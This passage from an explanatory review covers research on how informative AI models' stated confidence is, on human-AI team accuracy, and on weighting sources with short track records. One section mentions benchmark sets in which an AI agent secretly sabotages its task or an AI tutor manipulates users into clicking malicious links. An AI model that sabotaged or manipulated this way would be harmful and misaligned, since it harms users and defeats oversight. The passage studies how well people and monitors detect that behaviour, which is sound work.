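Among the AIs that were right 66% of the time, a higher AUROC led to better final answers. Participants with the 55%-accurate AI also did significantly better than those with any 66%-accurate AI whose AUROC was 0.89 or lower. They did about as well as the group whose 66%-accurate AI had the same AUROC as theirs, although the formula predicts that group would do five points better. With only 21 to 23 people per AI, the study could easily have missed a gap of that size.

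Random confidence did little harm here. Participants whose AI had an AUROC of 0.5 scored 67%, about what they would have scored by always copying it. With 100 rounds of feedback, they had a good chance to learn that the AI was right more often than they were and that its confidence didn't indicate when it was right.

Most people who use an AI system don't learn straight away whether each answer was right, and may never learn. The task was also artificial, and the researchers constructed the AI's confidence to have a chosen AUROC. The experiment is good evidence that people can use informative confidence under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often a real system's confidence is that informative, or how well people manage without feedback.

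### Most teams do worse than their best member

A human-AI team shows complementarity when it is more accurate than its best member alone. In the dots experiment, complementarity was more common and larger when the AI had a higher AUROC. Complementarity is unusual in the wider literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in average performance in standard deviations.

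Human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better (g = −0.23). The team beat both members when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these losses mostly reflect how people combine advice and don't show that a fitted formula would have done equally badly.

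One of the included papers tested several tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. Humans alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and the team 69%, so people would have done better by copying the AI. Humans alone were right 81% of the time at identifying birds in photographs and the team 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

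Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but the analysis recorded only whether an experiment displayed confidence, not how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging over systems with informative and uninformative confidence could easily hide the effect that Li and Steyvers found.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis* and again found losses. The update covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat humans alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with both members, they did worse than the better one (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and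 2023, which had left open that the losses might be limited to older AI.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers for the update. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so errors in the extracted data could have affected the estimates. The comparison with the better member also uses only 54 experiments. Still, the agreement with the 2024 result is notable because the two analyses share almost no studies.

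### Shared errors

A human can improve on an AI's answer only when the AI is wrong and the human is right. The Li and Steyvers formula assumes that the human is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. But the same questions are often hard for both, which leaves fewer mistakes for the human to catch.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and a human on 70. Their errors can overlap in different ways without changing either score:

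| | Independent errors | Shared errors | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 66 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| Only the human right | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Right when they agree | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| AI right when they disagree | 63% | 78% | 60% |

If the errors are independent, the human's answer has its usual weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The probability that the AI is right rises from 80% to 90% if the human agrees with it and falls to 63% if the human disagrees.

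With shared errors, the human agrees with the AI on 66 of the 80 questions the AI gets right (82.5%) and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong (80%). The likelihood ratio of the human's agreement is 0.825/0.80 = 1.03, a weight of only 0.03. Disagreement has a weight of 0.13 against the AI. A combiner who already has the AI's answer should give this human's answer almost no weight, even though the human is right as often as before. A combiner who still used a weight of 0.85 would be 90% sure of shared answers that are right only 80% of the time.

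Overlap between the human's and the AI's errors also limits what better confidence can achieve. If the AI's confidence identified all its wrong answers and the human then answered those questions, the team would be right 94% of the time with independent errors, 84% with shared errors, and 100% if the two never missed the same question.

### GPT-5-mini and 420 people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity on more realistic work. Their 1,586 questions included long-document comprehension, graduate-level science, factual research and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer and the average confidence it stated for that answer. More than 420 people recruited online also took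 part. Three to five of them answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

The researchers recalibrated the human and AI confidence with isotonic regression. They then used routing, in which a rule chooses either the AI's answer or the human one for each question. For example, one rule used the human answer only if human confidence was above one threshold and AI confidence was below another. They fitted the recalibration and the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

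The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the human majority on 49.9% and the best of the three routing rules on 69.3%. That rule's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone came from four more correct answers, three on factual research and one on graduate science. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm, so the result is compatible with no gain. They had planned for a gain of 1.6 points, based on earlier work on factual questions.

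Part of the reason is the 19-point gap in accuracy. An average human answer is more likely to be right only when the AI's chance of being right falls below about 50%, and routing kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions. If errors were independent and the AI's AUROC were 0.65, the Li and Steyvers formula would predict a team accuracy of 69.3%. The exact match with the observed figure is luck, but the calculation shows that moderate discrimination adds little when one member is much more accurate. With an AUROC of 0.80, the formula would predict 73%.

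The errors weren't independent either. Humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15.5% if errors had been independent. Roughly half of that gap comes from mixing easy and hard question sources. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, the AI was right 19% of the time and the human majority 13%. Independent errors within each source would still have left humans right and the AI wrong on about 12% of questions, so people and the AI also tended to fail on the same questions within a source. Perfect routing, which picks the right answer whenever either the humans or the AI has it, could have reached about 78% accuracy.

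Xu and colleagues then tried to make the humans more accurate. For the questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 such questions in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of this improvement was on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17 points. They gained only 5 points, which could have been chance, on questions it had got wrong. A team that can already use the AI's answer gains nothing when a human gives the same one, and routing with these assisted answers again reached only 69.3% on the full test set.

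### Was the confidence uninformative?

Xu and colleagues also blame the AI's confidence, which they describe as similarly distributed for right and wrong answers. Their measurements are more mixed. On 191 questions chosen for the AI's unusually low confidence, the best confidence measures had an AUROC of about 0.80. On 306 questions about deception, all 39 measures had an AUROC of about 0.5.

Confidence can have a high AUROC across a mixture of question sources only because it is lower on the harder ones. After recalibration, the AI's confidence had a Brier score of 0.174 on the test set. Replacing it with the AI's accuracy on each source, such as 87% for every factual research question and 19% for every question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, would have scored about 0.179. The confidence therefore seems to have added little information about which answers to trust within a source. Routing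 depended on that information because the researchers had already set separate thresholds for different sources.

The deception questions had some of the greatest potential for people and the AI to complement each other. In the SHADE-Arena set, both judged whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. They disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, compared with about 51% expected if their errors had been independent. The questions were yes/no, so one side was right whenever they disagreed. People were better at spotting familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI was better at noticing when a routine step departed from the instructions.

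In another set, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tried to manipulate its user. People noticed when the tutor was trying to get an email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. The human majority was 83% accurate and the AI was 82% accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by the type of threat, though these patterns come from a small number of examples.

Splitting questions into parts and sending people only the parts the AI was unsure about worsened results on these tasks. In one conversation, the tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across the deception tasks, the AI was highly confident about most such parts and answered them itself, and the final answers were wrong on all 17 deception questions in this test. Routing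 whole questions by confidence avoided that failure, but it scored exactly the same as the AI alone on all three deception sets.

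## How much does the stated confidence of current AI models reveal?

GPT-4.1's confidence only weakly indicated whether its answers in the block puzzle were correct, and GPT-5-mini's did not indicate whether its answers to questions about deception were correct. Those were two models on two unusual tasks. Researchers tested many more models in 2026, and their results vary widely, sometimes even for the same model. Some of the variation comes from how the researchers obtained the models' confidence.

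### Getting a confidence value from a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The user prompts the model to give its answer and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is right. This takes one request and works with any model, including those available only through an online interface.

A second way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "C" a probability of 70% on a question with four lettered options, its confidence in C is 70%. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the company that runs the model has to release them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models but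 could compare token probabilities with stated confidence for only three. OpenAI's o3 provided no probabilities, DeepSeek's weren't usable, and GPT-4o's covered only the five most likely tokens.

Token probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "therefore the answer is C", the final "C" gets a probability of almost 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful. In the three models with both measures, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities.

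The third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measure how often the answers agree. Researchers have to group free-text answers by meaning before comparing them. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question, which takes about ten times as much computation as asking once. This method works without access to the model's internals, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Anyone with the weights can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

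A model asked for its confidence may not give a usable answer. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a dataset of 33 models, in which OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B gave a readable confidence on only 520 of 1,500 questions. The software filled in 50 for the rest. The first version of the paper treated those values as the model's own and reported an unusual failure, with an AUROC of 0.53. The corrected version uses only the confidence ratings the model actually gave and reports an AUROC of 0.80, although those questions may not be typical of the full set.

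A model's stated confidence also depends on the format in which it is requested. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The three formats ranked the questions in quite different orders, which suggests they don't measure the same thing. The rank correlations were only 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

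The models stated a confidence of 90% or higher in 87% of responses. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model acting on its stated confidence would therefore never pass on a question where it stated 90% or higher, but the models passed on 27% of them.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

The 11 models in the study by Michael and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely between tests, as the figures for two OpenAI models show.

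| Test | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct | o3: confidence | o3: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on reading comprehension, where it was nearly always right. The newer o3 was underconfident on all four tests.

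The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to predict their age at death. The model also states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real chance. On average, the models were 34% confident of being within one year, when the real chance was 10%, and 81% confident of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92%.

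Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long found it in people. It can arise without any bias towards overconfidence. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A combiner therefore can't correct a model with one curve fitted to a mixture of tests. It should lower GPT-4o's average confidence from 86% to 36% on the logic puzzles and raise it from 79% to 93% on reading comprehension.

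Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

The reasoning models' better calibration may come partly from memorized data. An AI judge found strong signs that the models had memorized the actual life tables in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3. But it found almost no such signs in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and these two reasoning models still had expected calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.063, lower than any chat model's.

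The advantage didn't carry over to every task. In one test, the models judged answers to factual questions, and about half of the answers were invented. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the answers was 96%, although only 52% were correct. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence and was right 42% of the time.

### Discrimination in 33 models

Cacioli measured discrimination directly. In March and April 2026, 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a standard test of school and professional knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROCs ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 0.72. Larger and newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, while the small open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.79.

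Confidence was most informative on applied professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750. It was least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Models also got the applied questions wrong most often, so easier material alone doesn't explain the difference. Cacioli's suggested explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that a professional question often depends on a specific fact the model either knows or doesn't, while a model can reach a wrong answer to a formal problem through plausible steps.

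The ranking of subjects is an average over models and is a poor guide to any single one. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across the six subject groups in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (median correlation 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like an exception, with an AUROC of 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on natural science, a gap that its overall AUROC of 0.71 does not show.

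### Is the most accurate model the best calibrated?

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller test, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The 15 include GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter exact words from well-known books. The rest were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test.

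The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, but the two models' Brier scores both round to 0.103 and differ by far less than the variation between runs. The Brier score also reflects discrimination and accuracy as well as calibration. On expected calibration error (ECE), GPT-5 at its standard setting did slightly better than either model, but again by less than the variation between runs.

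The last column below helps separate these things by giving the Brier score each adviser would have earned if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as adviser E does.

| Adviser | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
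| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same Brier score, but Opus improved on its constant score by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Opus's answers were less accurate and its confidence was more useful. The volunteer improved by 0.103, more than any model, but one person is too few to say how people in general would compare.

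ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five models did worse than a "calibrated-random" score of 0.1875, which comes from guessing among four options and always stating 25%. That comparison is unfair to a model that is right more often. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its confidence improved on a constant statement of its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than that constant, so someone who took their numbers at face value would have done better to ignore them and use the models' overall accuracy.

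More reasoning effort seemed to help GPT-5 a little. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. On the unknowable questions, the best models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than their author intended.

### Similar calibration, twice the resolution

Studies that measure only stated confidence can't show whether another measure would have revealed more about the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten answers for the small Qwen2.5 models. Over all the test questions, the three measures had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE): 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, respectively.

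Those figures come from different sets of questions, because usable stated confidence was available for only 1,166 questions and the other two measures for about 2,400 each. On the 842 questions with all three measures, the ECEs are further apart.

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
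| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the best Brier score because its higher resolution outweighed its worse calibration. The researchers produced the stated confidence in this table by converting the five labels to probabilities and then recalibrating them. The low ECE of these probabilities therefore shows that the recalibration worked, but doesn't measure whether the models' own numbers are well calibrated. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%.

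The models were right on only 28% of the 842 questions, and the largest had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result is good evidence that measuring agreement can be worth the extra work when stated confidence is poor. It may help less with a model like Claude Opus 4.6.

### Which answer did the teenager write?

The least flattering results come from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026). Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Six models had to match each answer to its author's age and gender and state their confidence. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets.

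The first two columns below come from sessions with no background information. The third pools four versions of the matching task.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
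| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Of the six models, only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, and the other three were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence still matched its accuracy almost exactly.

These correlations come from more than 1,000 sessions that used the same three texts, so a negative correlation may show little more than that a model was most confident about the texts it tended to misplace. The significance tests also treat the three matches in a session as independent, although one wrong match forces another. Lee chose the texts because their style runs against stereotype, which makes them the kind of trick questions that could produce adviser G. Lee presents the study as a demonstration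 that the failure can happen, not an estimate of how often it does. A combiner would be wrong to reverse Grok's confident answers on other tasks because of this study.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 on MMLU, and it tied for the best Brier score in the 200-question test, but on the students' texts it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The model and the 0-to-100 confidence scale were the same in all three studies, so the difference most likely comes from the task.

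The way models are asked for their confidence explains other conflicting results. Cacioli compared the MMLU results for 20 models with an earlier test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. The correlation between the two sets of AUROCs was zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the earlier test, yet its numerical confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on the earlier test but had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57 on MMLU. The two tests also used different questions, so the format may not account for all of the differences. But the Qwen2.5 models answered the same questions in every format, and their confidence still changed almost completely.

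A model's calibration seems to depend less on the language of a question than on its subject. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the questions into Marathi changed the pattern of calibration little. Calibration was substantially worse on 201 new questions about local events, a subject the models had probably seen much less of in training.

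### What weak discrimination costs

Confidence is often used to decide when a system should decline to answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that is right on 75% of questions and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

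Li and Steyvers's bell curves reproduce the 52% figure if the 5% is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would then answer 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and decline the other 590. About 12% of its answers would still be wrong. A user who wanted only 5% of the answers they received to be wrong would need a much stricter threshold, which would discard about 94% of the right answers on the same curves.

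Earlier studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed mostly found AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Many of the models in those studies are old, but the 2026 figures for MMLU don't look very different. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and conjecture that models may never be able to separate their errors from their knowledge perfectly. On a test of obscure facts, most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the more cautious ones withheld many right answers.

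A combiner with other sources of information can give a doubtful answer less weight instead of discarding it. With the same accuracy and AUROC, an answer is right about 87% of the time when its confidence is one standard deviation above the midpoint of the two curves, and 58% of the time when it is one standard deviation below. On yes/no questions, those answers should get weights of 1.88 and 0.32, so even this weak confidence signal is worth using.

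### Where the bad numbers come from

Many researchers suspect that reward-based training, in which a model learns to produce responses that earn a high score from people or an automatic checker, causes overconfidence. If people prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. Lee cites a 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues which found that training on example answers tended to produce calibrated confidence, while several reward-based methods produced overconfidence. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions, which might have tested part of this idea, but they couldn't because the earlier version used essentially only two of the five confidence labels.

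Another suggested cause is that models imitate people, who tend to round their confidence to multiples of five. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence values from chat models on LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points and adds only about 0.0002 to a Brier score. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its values and Claude Haiku 3 rounded all of them, yet their ECEs were 0.063 and 0.267, a difference too large for rounding to explain. Using only a few high values, as the Qwen2.5 models did, is a bigger problem.

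The timing of the confidence question can also matter. Kale asked the two models for their confidence before they tried each problem, and again after showing them their own answer.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
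| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The clearest improvement was on maths, where Claude's confidence was useless before it solved the problem and fairly informative afterwards. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration got clearly worse and its AUROC fell, though the drop in AUROC could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's calibration improved on the same puzzles. Asking afterwards is usually better, but a system that uses confidence to decide whether to attempt a problem has to ask beforehand.

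### Training models to state better confidence

If rewards can teach overconfidence, a different reward might correct it. One method, RLCR, gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 20% earns −0.04. The model should learn to be accurate and to state lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong.

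Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, in this way. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its confidence didn't get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC). The model had mostly replaced some high confidence values with other high ones. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy fell by 39%, but its average confidence fell by only 10%.

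They trace the failure to the confidence the model stated before this training began. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reward-based training can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. For each possible confidence value, the size of the push towards or away from it is

- how often the model states that value × (the value's expected reward − the model's average reward)

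Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a question, but states 90% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other one. Counting only the penalty for miscalibration, the expected reward is −0.57 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The average is about −0.566, so stating 30% scores about 0.356 above average. Because the model states 30% in only 1% of attempts, the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.0036. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

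Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training on examples before the reward-based training begins. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which average to 60% across the 50 responses. The training examples include equal numbers of responses at each target value, so the model practises stating low confidence. It learns low confidence from wrong answers but copies the reasoning only from right ones.

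Wang and colleagues report that this first stage lowered calibration error and improved discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five reward-based methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also worked with other model families and other ways of expressing confidence.

Stated confidence has also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones between some commercial releases, though not always for the same reason. The AUROC can rise because the newer model correctly answers questions the older one got wrong, or because it is less sure of the errors it still makes. Cacioli compared Google's Gemma 3 27B with Gemma 4 31B, whose AUROC was 0.77, up from 0.57. The older model had given 321 wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%. The newer model corrected 83% of these but was about as sure of the rest. Its confidence averaged 91% on the questions that it got wrong and the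 older model had got right.

Claude Opus improved in the other way, with its AUROC rising from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5. Version 4.5 fixed only 35% of version 4.1's 80 confident errors, but average confidence in the errors it repeated fell from 89% to 81%. Versions 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0.81 and 0.79, so discrimination stopped improving even as accuracy continued to rise.

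## How much evidence is needed before a source is down-weighted?

Cacioli had up to 1,500 answers from each model. A new user of an AI system may know how 20 or 50 of its answers turned out, and has to decide from those how much to trust it.

Twenty answers are often enough to tell adviser B, who is right 80% of the time, from the coin-flipper C. B has an 80% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right, while C has only a 2% chance. It takes more data to find out whether B's confidence predicts its accuracy, because the combiner has to compare B's accuracy at different confidence levels.

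### Comparing two confidence levels

Suppose a source gives n answers at each of two confidence levels and is right on shares f₁ and f₂ of them. The standard error of the gap between the two shares, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

- √[(f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)) / n]

Adviser A is right 95% of the time at one level and 65% at the other. With 20 answers per level, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is 0.117, so the expected gap of 0.30 is about 2.6 standard errors. A combiner who accepts the gap as real only if it measures at least two standard errors will therefore detect it about 70% of the time.

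Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. If the true shares are 85% and 75%, the expected gap equals two standard errors only at 126 answers per level, and the observed gap will still fall short of that about half the time. For an 80% chance of observing a gap of at least two standard errors, the combiner needs about 250 answers per level.

If a source's answers are split evenly between two confidence levels with similar accuracy, the gap in accuracy between them has twice the standard error of the overall accuracy. Measuring the gap as precisely as the overall accuracy therefore takes four times as many answers.

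An accurate source's confidence is especially hard to judge because the source makes few errors to compare with its right answers. If confidence scores are random and have no ties, the AUROC has a standard error of √[(R + W + 1) / (12RW)], where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 80 right and 20 wrong, random confidence will usually give an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.64. With 95 right and 5 wrong, the range is 0.24 to 0.76, which includes Cacioli's median of 0.72.

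### Twelve right out of twenty

A source that gets 12 of 20 answers right has an observed accuracy of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of 39% to 78%. Using the observed accuracy would give its answers a weight of 0.41, but the weights across that interval range from −0.46 to 1.27.

This record is still evidence about which kind of source produced it. A coin-flipper is 5.4 times as likely as an adviser with 80% accuracy to get exactly 12 right. If the combiner gave the two kinds equal probability at the start, the probability that the source is the 80% accurate adviser is now about 16%.

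Usually the combiner has more than two kinds of source to consider. They can then shrink the observed accuracy towards the accuracy they would have expected beforehand:

- estimated accuracy = (number right + m × expected accuracy) / (number of answers + m)

Here m is the number of answers the prior expectation counts for. Suppose comparable sources average 75% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Then m is about 20, so the estimate after 12 right out of 20 is 27/40, or 67.5%, and the weight is 0.73. After 120 right out of 200, the estimate is 61%, because the record counts for much more than the prior.

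Shrinking also prevents extreme reactions to short records. If the combiner took the records at face value, it would give infinite weight to the next answer from a source with 20 right out of 20, and it would reverse the answers of a source with 8 right out of 20. Shrinking with the same prior gives estimates of 87.5% and 57.5%, so the combiner would follow both sources but give the second little weight.

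The same formula works for confidence if the combiner shrinks the accuracy at each confidence level towards the source's overall accuracy. Suppose a source is right on 17 of 20 answers given with 95% confidence and 15 of 20 given with 65%. If m is 40, the estimates are 82% and 78%, so the combiner treats the two levels almost alike. A combiner who knows that similar models have informative confidence should instead shrink towards the pattern typical of those models.

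### Why small samples exaggerate calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading in small samples because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy raise it, whichever direction they go in. Adviser A is perfectly calibrated, so its true ECE is zero, but with 20 answers at each confidence level, its measured ECE will average about 0.06.

Using more bins increases the calibration error that arises by chance, because each bin holds fewer answers. With 200 answers at about 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated adviser would average an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 with one bin and 0.07 with ten equally full bins. The best models on the 200-question *Confidence Bench* had ECEs of about 0.07, and some of that error may be due to chance.

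Too few bins can hide real errors, for example when B's two confidence levels fall in the same bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) divides the error in a measured ECE into a part due to binning and a part due to limited data. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE without some assumption about the source.

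Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating classifiers whose true calibration they knew. The usual method, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

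They recommend putting equal numbers of answers in each bin. They also propose adding bins only while accuracy keeps rising with confidence from bin to bin, because any fall is probably noise. That assumption is reasonable for most classifiers, but it fails for adviser G, who is less accurate when more confident. The method would put all G's answers in one bin and report an ECE of 0.30 instead of 0.45. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits the calibration curve on one set of answers and measures the error on another, so that noise in the curve doesn't count as miscalibration.

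### New subjects and new versions

A source's long record may come from questions on other subjects. Accuracy and calibration vary between subjects, so a combiner would ideally keep a separate record for each one, but each record would then be short.

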